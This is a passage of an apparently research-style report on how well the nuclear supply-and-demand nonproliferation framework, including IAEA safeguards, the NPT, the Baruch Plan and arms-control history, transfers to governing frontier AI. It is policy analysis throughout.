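# How well the nuclear supply-and-demand framework transfers to AI governance

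## The supply and demand sides of nuclear proliferation, and the evidence for each

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them (horizontal) or the growth of arsenals in states that already have them (vertical). Governments have tried to limit it since 1945, and scholars sort these efforts into two kinds. Supply-side measures, such as export controls, secrecy and guarding materials, make a bomb harder to obtain. Demand-side measures make a state want a bomb less, for instance by having an ally promise to defend it or having its neighbours give up the bomb too. Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the American nuclear community has been divided since 1945 over which works better.

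To build a bomb, a state needs both willingness and opportunity, as Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, drawing on earlier work by Debs and Monteiro. In principle, then, either demand-side measures, which reduce willingness, or supply-side measures, which restrict opportunity, could stop proliferation alone. The dispute is over which kind has limited proliferation so far, and which can continue to do so.

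Whether any of this carries over to advanced AI is an open question. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which at the frontier takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of computing power ("compute"). After that, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, and developers of open-weight models let anybody download a copy. AI is also dual-use, with both civilian and harmful uses. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* already analyses AI proliferation in terms similar to those used for nuclear weapons. In its account, an actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, and export controls raise that cost for a limited time. How much to expect from applying nuclear nonproliferation tools to AI depends on why they worked for nuclear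 weapons and how strong the evidence is that they did.

### How supply-side measures work

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and a builder has to raise that share greatly, now usually with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a builder has to separate it chemically in a reprocessing plant. Bomb design did not stay secret for long, but fissile material remained hard to get. Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk*, calls it the limiting factor and the plants that make it the places to watch.

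Another reason to watch the material is that its production is easier to detect than the assembly of a weapon. Enrichment and reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large installations, as Allison and Herzog point out, while final assembly can happen in a small laboratory. An inspector who waited for signs of assembly would probably come too late.

Under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, states declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations using operating records, on-site visits, seals and cameras. The agency measures material in "significant quantities", the amounts from which it assumes a bomb could be made: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can therefore look for missing material without having to judge a government's intentions, which nobody can inspect. If the records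 show 40 kg of plutonium and inspectors can find only 32 kg, enough for a bomb is missing, whatever the government's explanation.

The unit is partly a convention, though. In the 1980s, American intelligence analysts asked whether North Korea would develop and test a weapon. By the early 1990s, Hymans recounts in the *Nonproliferation Review*, they had changed their measure. North Korea still hadn't tested a weapon, but they asserted that it had weapons because it had allegedly accumulated one significant quantity with the intent to use it.

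The larger weakness is that basic safeguards cover only what states declare. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme that inspectors largely missed until after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea and Romania secretly extracted plutonium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and wider access, but only in states that accept it (about 140, by Robichaud's count). Because the rules allow national enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, a government can also come very close to a bomb without breaking them, which scholars call hedging.

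Export controls apply one step earlier, when nuclear items are sold. In 1974 a group of exporting states drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear items whose sale would require IAEA safeguards in the buying country. India tested a nuclear device the same year, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines that members then write into their own law. Members tightened the guidelines after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme, and in 2008 they exempted India from the condition that a buyer place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The market has also become harder to police. Carnegie Endowment (2013) cited outsourcing by nuclear firms, brokers in countries outside the group, and new suppliers, including China and India, with little history of commitment to controls.

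### How demand-side measures work

A security guarantee is the most direct way to reduce demand. If a state wants the bomb because it fears attack, an ally with nuclear weapons can promise to deter the attack for it. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), introducing a collection of quantitative studies, report that such guarantees reduce the recipient's incentive to build its own weapons. The United States explicitly offered its allies protection in return for restraint, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. A guarantee reduces demand only to the extent that the protected state believes it. Dalton (2026) examines what would follow if Washington's increasingly transactional dealings with its allies led them to acquire nuclear weapons, and considers it wishful thinking that the weapons would solve their security problems.

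Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept safeguards in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty's inspections restrict supply, and its benefits are meant to lower demand. These aims can conflict, because engineers trained on a reactor provided as a benefit gain skills that could also be used in a weapons programme.

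In nuclear-weapon-free zones, neighbours exchange promises to forgo nuclear weapons. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first such treaty, the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), and promised not to make, acquire, test or possess them. Two rivals can use a zone to reassure each other if each would prefer to go without nuclear weapons but fears that the other won't. Both the zones and the NPT rest on a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons at all, which grew alongside the taboo against using them. Robichaud suspects that this norm has mattered more than guarantees, controls or pressure.

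Sanctions and force are harder to classify as supply or demand measures. When Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, it acted on supply by destroying the means to build a weapon. But a threat of bombing or sanctions acts on demand, because it changes the consequences a government expects if it tries to build one. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions rarely stop a programme already under way, and that their main effect is to deter states with much to lose from ever starting one. If so, the governments that do end up under sanctions are the stubborn ones, and counting only those cases understates how well sanctions work. Other forms of pressure may do harm. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compares policies individually and finds that some of the most prominent coercive ones carry the greatest risk of backfiring,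 while offers of lasting cooperation have the best prospects.

The right demand-side tool depends on why a state wants the bomb. Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three models. In the security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival threatens it, and a security guarantee may help. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the state, such as scientists, officers or politicians seeking votes, so a guarantee may not address the reason for building it. In the norms model, a government seeks the bomb as a symbol of modern great-power status, or renounces it to show that it is a responsible member of the international community.

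### The record since 1963

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was relying on a secret study from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, who expected eight new nuclear states by 1973 and many more soon afterwards as costs fell. Of those eight, China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built weapons (South Africa then dismantled its six), while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not, and far fewer states followed than he had expected.

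Robichaud argues that the forecasters were wrong because they took the barriers to be technical when they were political. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it was physically able to. Since then, most of the countries that could have built a bomb have weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it, and about two dozen states now keep some latent capability as a hedge. The claim applies only to horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming some 57,000 nuclear weapons at each other when the Cold War ended.

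Some states that could have built nuclear weapons did not, which is good evidence that supply controls alone cannot explain the record. It is weaker evidence for any particular demand-side tool, because a state with no interest in the bomb would have abstained anyway. The record could still change. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed document, as Perry World House (2026) reports. American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to give up its programme in negotiations have not succeeded so far.

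### What the statistical studies found

Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to separate the effects of supply and demand using data on many countries over many years. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) divided the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate how a factor changes the chance that a state takes the next step in a given year, if it has not already done so. Economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak integration into the world economy were all associated with more proliferation. The last three look like demand factors, while economic development mostly reflects a state's means, which belong to the supply side.

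In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Jo and Gartzke examined separately why states start nuclear weapons programmes and why they come to possess weapons. They also measured each state's latent capacity to produce them. Security concerns helped predict both outcomes. Technological capability also helped predict programmes, while economic capacity and domestic politics helped predict possession. NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had deterred proliferation worldwide.

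Two studies from 2009 emphasise supply. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive" assistance, such as help with weapon design or with building enrichment and reprocessing plants. At a later event reported by Carnegie Endowment (2010), Kroenig and David Albright discussed how states, firms and illicit networks aid would-be proliferators, which rarely acquire nuclear weapons on their own. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, examined civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even peaceful help made a state more likely to begin a weapons programme, especially if it also faced a security threat. Brown and Kaplow later found much the same for technical cooperation projects run by the IAEA, which is also responsible for inspections.

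Others think the danger of civilian aid is overstated. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, grants that an energy programme adds technical capacity, but argues that it also makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and gives a state more to lose from sanctions. Gibbons (2020), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that studies of individual recipients miss how nuclear supply has strengthened the wider effort against proliferation. If so, supplying a reactor can make it easier for one state to build weapons and still reduce overall demand for them by keeping states inside the nonproliferation regime.

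A test that Mark Bell published in 2016 suggests that these correlations are not very reliable. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight 2023), a critical but largely sympathetic reply, summarises his methods. Bell took 31 variables from the literature and checked whether each kept its effect when the other variables in the model changed ("extreme bounds" analysis). He also fitted models on some cases and used them to predict the rest ("cross-validation"), and he ran random forests, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of causes. The models predicted unseen cases poorly, and no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation.

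Guarantees and export controls may still have an effect despite this evidence. There are few nuclear states and many proposed causes, and Bell warned that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a factor is unimportant. Solingen and Malnight add that some of the measures don't capture the theories well. For example, trade openness is a poor measure of whether a ruling coalition wants to join the world economy. Solingen's comparative work closely links that desire to decisions to give up nuclear weapons. The causes may also have changed as technology spread and the NPT was established. Kaplow (2024) tests this by training models on a moving window of years.

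Selection is a further problem that more data would not solve. States choose whether to join the NPT, and those with no interest in the bomb join readily, so members could proliferate less even if the treaty had no effect. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* examines whether the effect can be identified at all, since membership cannot be assigned at random. North Korea illustrates the practical consequences. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, found that academic theories had generally failed to predict that it would acquire the bomb.

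### Whether supply controls still bind

Case histories show the supply side in more detail than the regressions do. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the gas centrifuge, now the usual route to a bomb. He reviewed the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and read declassified British and American government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Nextgov (2014) reported that fourteen countries had done so with minimal technical and human resources. The technology had not advanced since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing caught up, and Kemp dates the disappearance of the barrier to the 1970s and 1980s.

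Kemp wants policy to turn back towards motives, but controls still have value, and he does not call for scrapping them. In an interview with MIT News, he said the remaining difficulty is running a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at that because of weaknesses in their own institutions, and technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

*Frustration and Delay* (Koch, 2019) finds that supply controls slow weapons programmes even when they don't stop them. This is compatible with Kemp's position, which concerns whether a determined state can build a bomb, not how long it takes. Koch's later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, describes weapons programmes as a series of choices to speed up or turn back as budgets, threats and outside pressure change. On that view, delay matters more because each extra year gives a government another chance to reconsider, or an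 ally another chance to persuade it. Supply controls then work largely by giving demand-side measures time, and they only postpone the bomb if nobody uses that time.

### The conditions behind the record

Neither the supply-side nor the demand-side tools would have achieved what they did without some favourable facts about nuclear weapons and the state of the world when they appeared. Each of these facts can be inferred from how the tools work, though no single study tests them together.

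- The builders were states. A guarantee, a treaty or a sanction needs a government at the other end, and there were few enough governments to bargain with one by one. Demand-side measures depend on this most heavily. Private suppliers, like the smuggling network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, strained the system but did not build bombs for themselves.

- The key input was scarce and detectable. Export controls and safeguards both assume a material that few can make and that inspectors can count. Centrifuges have weakened this condition, since a clandestine centrifuge plant is extremely hard to find.

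- Civilian use could be separated from military use, at least roughly. A state can run power reactors on fuel that is useless for a bomb, which let the NPT offer electricity and medicine as a reward for restraint and gave inspectors a line to check. The separation fails at the enrichment plant, where the same machines can serve either purpose, and that is where hedging begins.

- There was a recognisable threshold. A test explosion is unmistakable, and a significant quantity gives inspectors a number to work with before one happens. Without some such line it is hard to say who has broken a promise, or when a sanction is due.

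- The major powers broadly agreed on the danger. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon does, and Washington and Moscow, enemies in nearly everything else, both wanted fewer states to have it. Even so, the controls took about three decades to become serious, and it took shocks such as India's test in 1974 and the exposure of Iraq's programme in 1991 to bring governments that far.

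## What historical case studies conclude: the Baruch Plan and nuclear arms control

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed an international authority to control the technology. This first attempt at nuclear control failed within six months. It was far more ambitious than later controls, which took about three decades to become serious. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They chose it because great powers have rarely discussed so seriously how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and because influential Americans considered giving up their country's monopoly.

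### The plans of 1946

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official there, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, drafted most of its report. The committee assumed that inspections alone would not be enough, so it proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. States could still operate power reactors, on fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing was speculative, and it never worked as hoped. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the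 report did not say when the country would stop making them.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the Acheson-Lilienthal committee's proposal, and Baruch changed it. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, private industry would keep much of the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the committee had deliberately left enforcement out because it did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

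Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Historians believe the Soviet Union didn't expect the United States to accept this. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council, so they went no further.

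### Why the talks failed

States have to carry out an agreement like this in stages, and the order matters. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have begun by submitting to a survey of its resources. The United States would have given up nothing comparable at that point, and could have quit the agreement and kept the results. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made much the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were that Americans did not know how far its scientists had got or how much uranium it had, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite defect, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

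Smaller steps would help only up to a point, because a country that stops halfway through dismantling its arsenal still has the other half, while a country that has allowed a survey of its mines cannot take back the information. The two sides may also disagree about what each step is worth. These problems don't depend on uranium, so they would probably also arise in an AI agreement if one side were ahead and the other side's best protection were secrecy.

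The second mechanism, which Zaidi and Dafoe take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side can leave the other open to attack. Soviet leaders had reason to worry about this, since several American generals wanted to destroy the Soviet programme by force, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. American planners had great difficulty choosing targets because they knew little about where the facilities were, and inspectors would have located them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given Washington enough information without looking like an existential threat to Moscow.

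The trade-off eased later, as states learned to monitor each other from outside. Burr (2009), an edited collection of declassified documents, recounts how an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska in September 1949 caught debris from the first Soviet test in its filters, without any inspector having to enter the Soviet Union. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos, credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with eventually breaking the deadlock over inspections. However, air sampling detects a bomb only after it explodes.

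Neither government much wanted an agreement. Many American officials expected to keep their lead for years, and thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a smaller postwar army. Baruch and his team preferred no deal to a compromise. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) describes cables in which Stalin, in November 1946, approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. A few weeks earlier, a scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Holloway does not take the cables as evidence that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

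Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had so many causes of failure that removing one would not have saved them. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two powers, or much less conflict between them in Europe and Asia.

Their other lessons concern how governments behave:

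- Radical proposals can become official policy if a technology is disruptive enough and normal politics seems to have failed.
- Officials who think mainly in terms of national power may support such proposals, and their support matters, but they drop it quickly. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946.
- Experts can shape policy if they are politically skilled. Oppenheimer wrote much of the American proposal, but he made a bad impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance.
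- Secrecy leads to bad decisions even among those it is meant to serve. One American war plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven at the end of that year.

### The episode as a test of supply and demand

This report, not Zaidi and Dafoe, divides the episode into supply and demand. The main American supply-side measure was a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of world output. He usually said that a Soviet bomb was twenty years away. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime science policy, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy rules stifled those who disagreed with Groves, and he could always reply that they had not seen the information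 he had.

Groves was right that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, but wrong to think that this would hold the programme back for long. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that Soviet ore often contained only 1–2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the high-grade ore the Americans controlled. By 1946 the Soviet Union was mining usable deposits in the Urals, and it took much more from eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia. A State Department memo accompanying an intelligence report of July 1949 put annual Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide, of which 470 to 700 tons came from outside the country.

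American analysts had evidence that the Soviet programme was large. From early 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from its ore, and the analysts could think of no other use for so much of it. They calculated that it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they concluded that the programme could not be that big, because they believed the Soviet Union did not have the ore.

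The forecast barely changed after that. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and called mid-1950 "remotely possible". The joint intelligence report of July 1949 and a CIA report of 24 August kept the same dates. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August, but Burr found the 1953 date again in a CIA paper of 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

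Buying up uranium may have gained some time, since Steury agrees that poor ore was a real handicap. That would fit Koch's finding about delay. But confidence in the measure probably made the Americans less willing to bargain. Officials who believed they had until 1953, or 1965, had little reason to offer major concessions in 1946.

On the demand side, nothing the United States offered changed Stalin's wish for a bomb. A security guarantee works when a state fears someone other than the guarantor, and Stalin feared the United States. That left a share in peaceful atomic energy and a promise that the United States would disarm at the end. The episode is weak evidence against demand-side tools in general, because nobody tried a serious one on the Soviet Union, but it is better evidence that the tools that later worked on American allies would do little to persuade a main rival. This matters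 for AI because proposals for an agreement usually focus on the United States and China.

### How closely 1946 resembles the present

Zaidi and Dafoe themselves list many differences between the nuclear case and AI. They say that private firms develop AI, the field is more open, and the technology already has wide commercial use and lower barriers to entry. Its risks are harder to see, its accidents are harder to manage, verification is harder, and its strategic value has no obvious plateau. The 1946 talks also followed a terrible war and the bombing of two cities, and the powers involved were more opposed to each other, and knew less about each other, than today's powers. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote this in 2021, and four of the points look somewhat different in 2026.

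The difference in secrecy between nuclear and AI development has narrowed. Leading AI companies now hold back their strongest models and publish little about how they train them, although open-weight models follow some months behind. That makes the warning about Groves more relevant, since a few insiders again know much more than the officials who have to judge their claims. But secrecy might still fail as a supply-side measure. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, that the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

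The risks of AI are easier to see than they were in 2021, but there has still been nothing like Hiroshima. Nic Lewis, a Los Alamos historian whom Summerscales interviewed, asks whether the world is "in September 1945, for AI". By September 1945, though, two cities had been destroyed and the weapon's effects were obvious. People who fear the worst from AI still have to argue from tests, smaller incidents and forecasts. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that shock makes radical proposals politically possible, there has been less of it to help such proposals in AI governance.

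In some ways, the political setting is also less favourable now than when the Baruch Plan failed. In 1946 the great powers had just won a war together and founded the United Nations. NIPP, an American defence-policy institute, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an AI race, and quotes Vice President Vance telling a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. China responded that July with its own plan for global AI governance. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers were less locked into zero-sum relations than Truman and Stalin were. That may still be true, because the American and Chinese economies are so closely tied, but it is harder to defend now.

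Strategic value matters most for a bargain. Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little, so it can accept limits without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no such plateau for AI, and there is still no sign of one. If each improvement keeps bringing an advantage, a country that agrees to stop gives up more the longer the agreement lasts. Hatz describes a substitute for the plateau that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. Rivals would be able to sabotage each other's AI infrastructure, and that threat would deter any of them from trying to dominate with superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability. Mutual vulnerability would then restrain them even as AI kept getting more useful.

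Mutual vulnerability is also central to how Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND contrasted the Baruch Plan with the NPT in 2025. On Hatz's account, they argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT, they say, became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. They infer that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. They think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from restraint.

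The comparison is useful, but the Baruch Plan and the NPT also had different targets. The Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up a bomb it was already trying to build, while the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their weapons. The NPT's success is therefore little evidence of whether two leading rivals can restrain each other. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous systems away from everyone else. Other countries could fairly object to that, as many have to the NPT.

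### What later arms control suggests about military AI

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, looks at nuclear arms control more widely and is more hopeful. In *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control* (2018), Maas disputes the common assumptions that military AI arms races are inevitable and that states will ignore calls to govern military AI that conflict with their interests. *How Viable is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) adds a third lesson, about accidents.

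The first lesson is that norms can slow or counter proliferation once institutions support them. This demand-side claim agrees with Robichaud's view of the nuclear norm. The evidence for it has the same selection problem as the evidence for the NPT. Nuclear norms also took decades to form, after an attack that everyone knew about.

Maas's second lesson is that even small "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and can explain it to governments, can bring about arms control if they organise well. In the 2018 paper he argues that they can curb vertical proliferation. The scientists of 1946 fit this argument poorly. They were organised, famous and mostly right about how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, but they still lost once Truman and Baruch were making the decisions. Expert communities probably need a government that is already looking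 for a way out of the arms race.

The third lesson comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1980s theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and failures spread quickly, some accidents will happen however careful the operators are. Maas expects many military uses of AI to be prone to such accidents, and concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. For example, if a treaty requires an officer to approve each strike, but the officer has a few seconds and sees only the system's recommendation, the state can comply and still have an accident. Neither the supply side nor the demand side of the framework covers this problem, because it arises among states that already have the technology.

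Maas accepts that nuclear weapons and AI differ in key ways. Hatz sees the main difference as AI being a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, so competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. Maas's lessons are therefore about weapons that use AI and carry over less well to general-purpose models that a company sells to millions of people.

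In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that control may be possible in specific cases. They explain past successes and failures by the desirability of arms control, which weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible people think it is, and its feasibility, which covers the social and political factors that affect whether control can succeed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but did not ban possession or provide for enforcement. Summerscales notes that the major powers still largely refrained from using them in the Second World War. The atomic bomb was at least as horrible, but many American officials valued it too highly to give it up.

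Desirability fits the demand side fairly well. Feasibility has no clear place in the supply-demand division, because two states may both want fewer weapons and still fail to agree on a rule or trust each other to keep it. This was part of the difficulty with the Baruch Plan in 1946. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) discusses several characteristics of AI that make it hard to control, and recommends steps governments could take now to make later agreements more likely.

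### What one case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the years they studied amount to a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to pay less attention to the outcome than to the decisions along the way. This is sensible, but it also makes "overdetermined" too strong a word for the case. They can show that many obstacles were present, but they can't test whether removing one of them in 1946 would have changed the result.

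The Soviet evidence is also thin, as they acknowledge, and their verdict depends heavily on what Stalin would have accepted. The cables Holloway describes mostly concern public negotiating positions. Gromyko made the firmest statement when he said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but that was forty years later. The crash programme of August 1945 is better evidence, although a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away.

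AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the nuclear analogy inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that much of the historical research does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike. It can supply concepts, identify approaches that failed, or make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. This reply works for the staging problem, which is a matter of bargaining and has little to do with physics. It is less useful to anyone who wants to copy an institution, because whether the copy works depends on the differences between the two technologies.

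Some studies compare several historical cases. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements, including the one that created the IAEA. The version of Scharre and Lamberth's study published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, gives more pages to past attempts at arms control than to its main argument. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that a nuclear-style regime may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor and control.

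## Four differences between AI and nuclear technology, and which tools each one weakens

Nuclear controls relied on four conditions that AI meets less well: states built the technology, civilian use was roughly separable from military use, the key material was scarce, and inspectors had a threshold to monitor. Most writers on these differences judge the nuclear analogy as a whole, so sorting their findings into supply and demand requires interpretation.

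### Companies build frontier AI

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. The tools that reduce a state's demand for nuclear weapons offer companies little. A security guarantee protects against attack, but companies mostly fear their competitors. The NPT rewards restraint with civilian technology, which AI companies already have and sell. The closest equivalent to a security guarantee would be a promise that competitors will face the same limits. Without one, a developer that weakens its safety standards gives the others a market incentive to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out.

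But governments don't have to bargain with companies, because they can legislate. A company can't withdraw from the law of the country where it operates, as a state can withdraw from the NPT on 90 days' notice. Rost's ratings of existing arrangements lend this some support. AI developers' voluntary commitments fail on four of six criteria. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can order recalls and withdraw authorisation, as strong on accountability and on correcting mistakes in medical devices that use AI. These are one person's ratings, and Rost says the sample can't show whether the commitments fail because the models are so capable or because the commitments are voluntary. If they fail because they are voluntary, legislation could fix much of the problem.

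Treaties can also reach companies through their governments. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nuclear safeguards already apply to many private energy companies. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, under which states are responsible for what their companies do in space.

Domestic law also offers some demand-side tools. Hatz describes work on nuclear liability law, which makes the plant operator responsible for accidents, often caps the amount owed, and requires insurance or a government indemnity. An AI developer that had to insure against a catastrophe would have a financial incentive to avoid the riskiest models, though a low cap would remove most of that incentive.

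All of this depends on the government wanting restraint. If officials see their companies' lead as a national asset, the demand comes from the state again, and treaty bargains and guarantees can address it. Private development therefore weakens these tools less than it first seems to, because a treaty can commit a state to restraining its companies. However, national law does not cover foreign developers, and strict rules may push some activity abroad.

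Private development also makes supply harder to restrict. Companies have a commercial incentive to make trained models widely available, as AI Frontiers observes, whereas no government has sold finished nuclear weapons commercially.

### Civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart

Klyman and Piliero think a sharp line between civil and military programmes made nuclear nonproliferation much easier. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that aim to keep those countries' programmes civil. The partner receives fuel for light-water reactors and agrees not to enrich uranium. AI has no such line, because a system that helps scientists make new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

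AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector. Controls on AI therefore cost more, and governments will face more pressure to grant exceptions.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) break "dual-use" into two properties and apply them to 24 military technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is high, close inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

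States have often coped when a technology had only one of these problems. Ships are very widely used, but warships look different from cargo ships, so rivals can check limits on warships without much access. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections without revealing much else. Arms control almost never emerged for technologies that had both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons.

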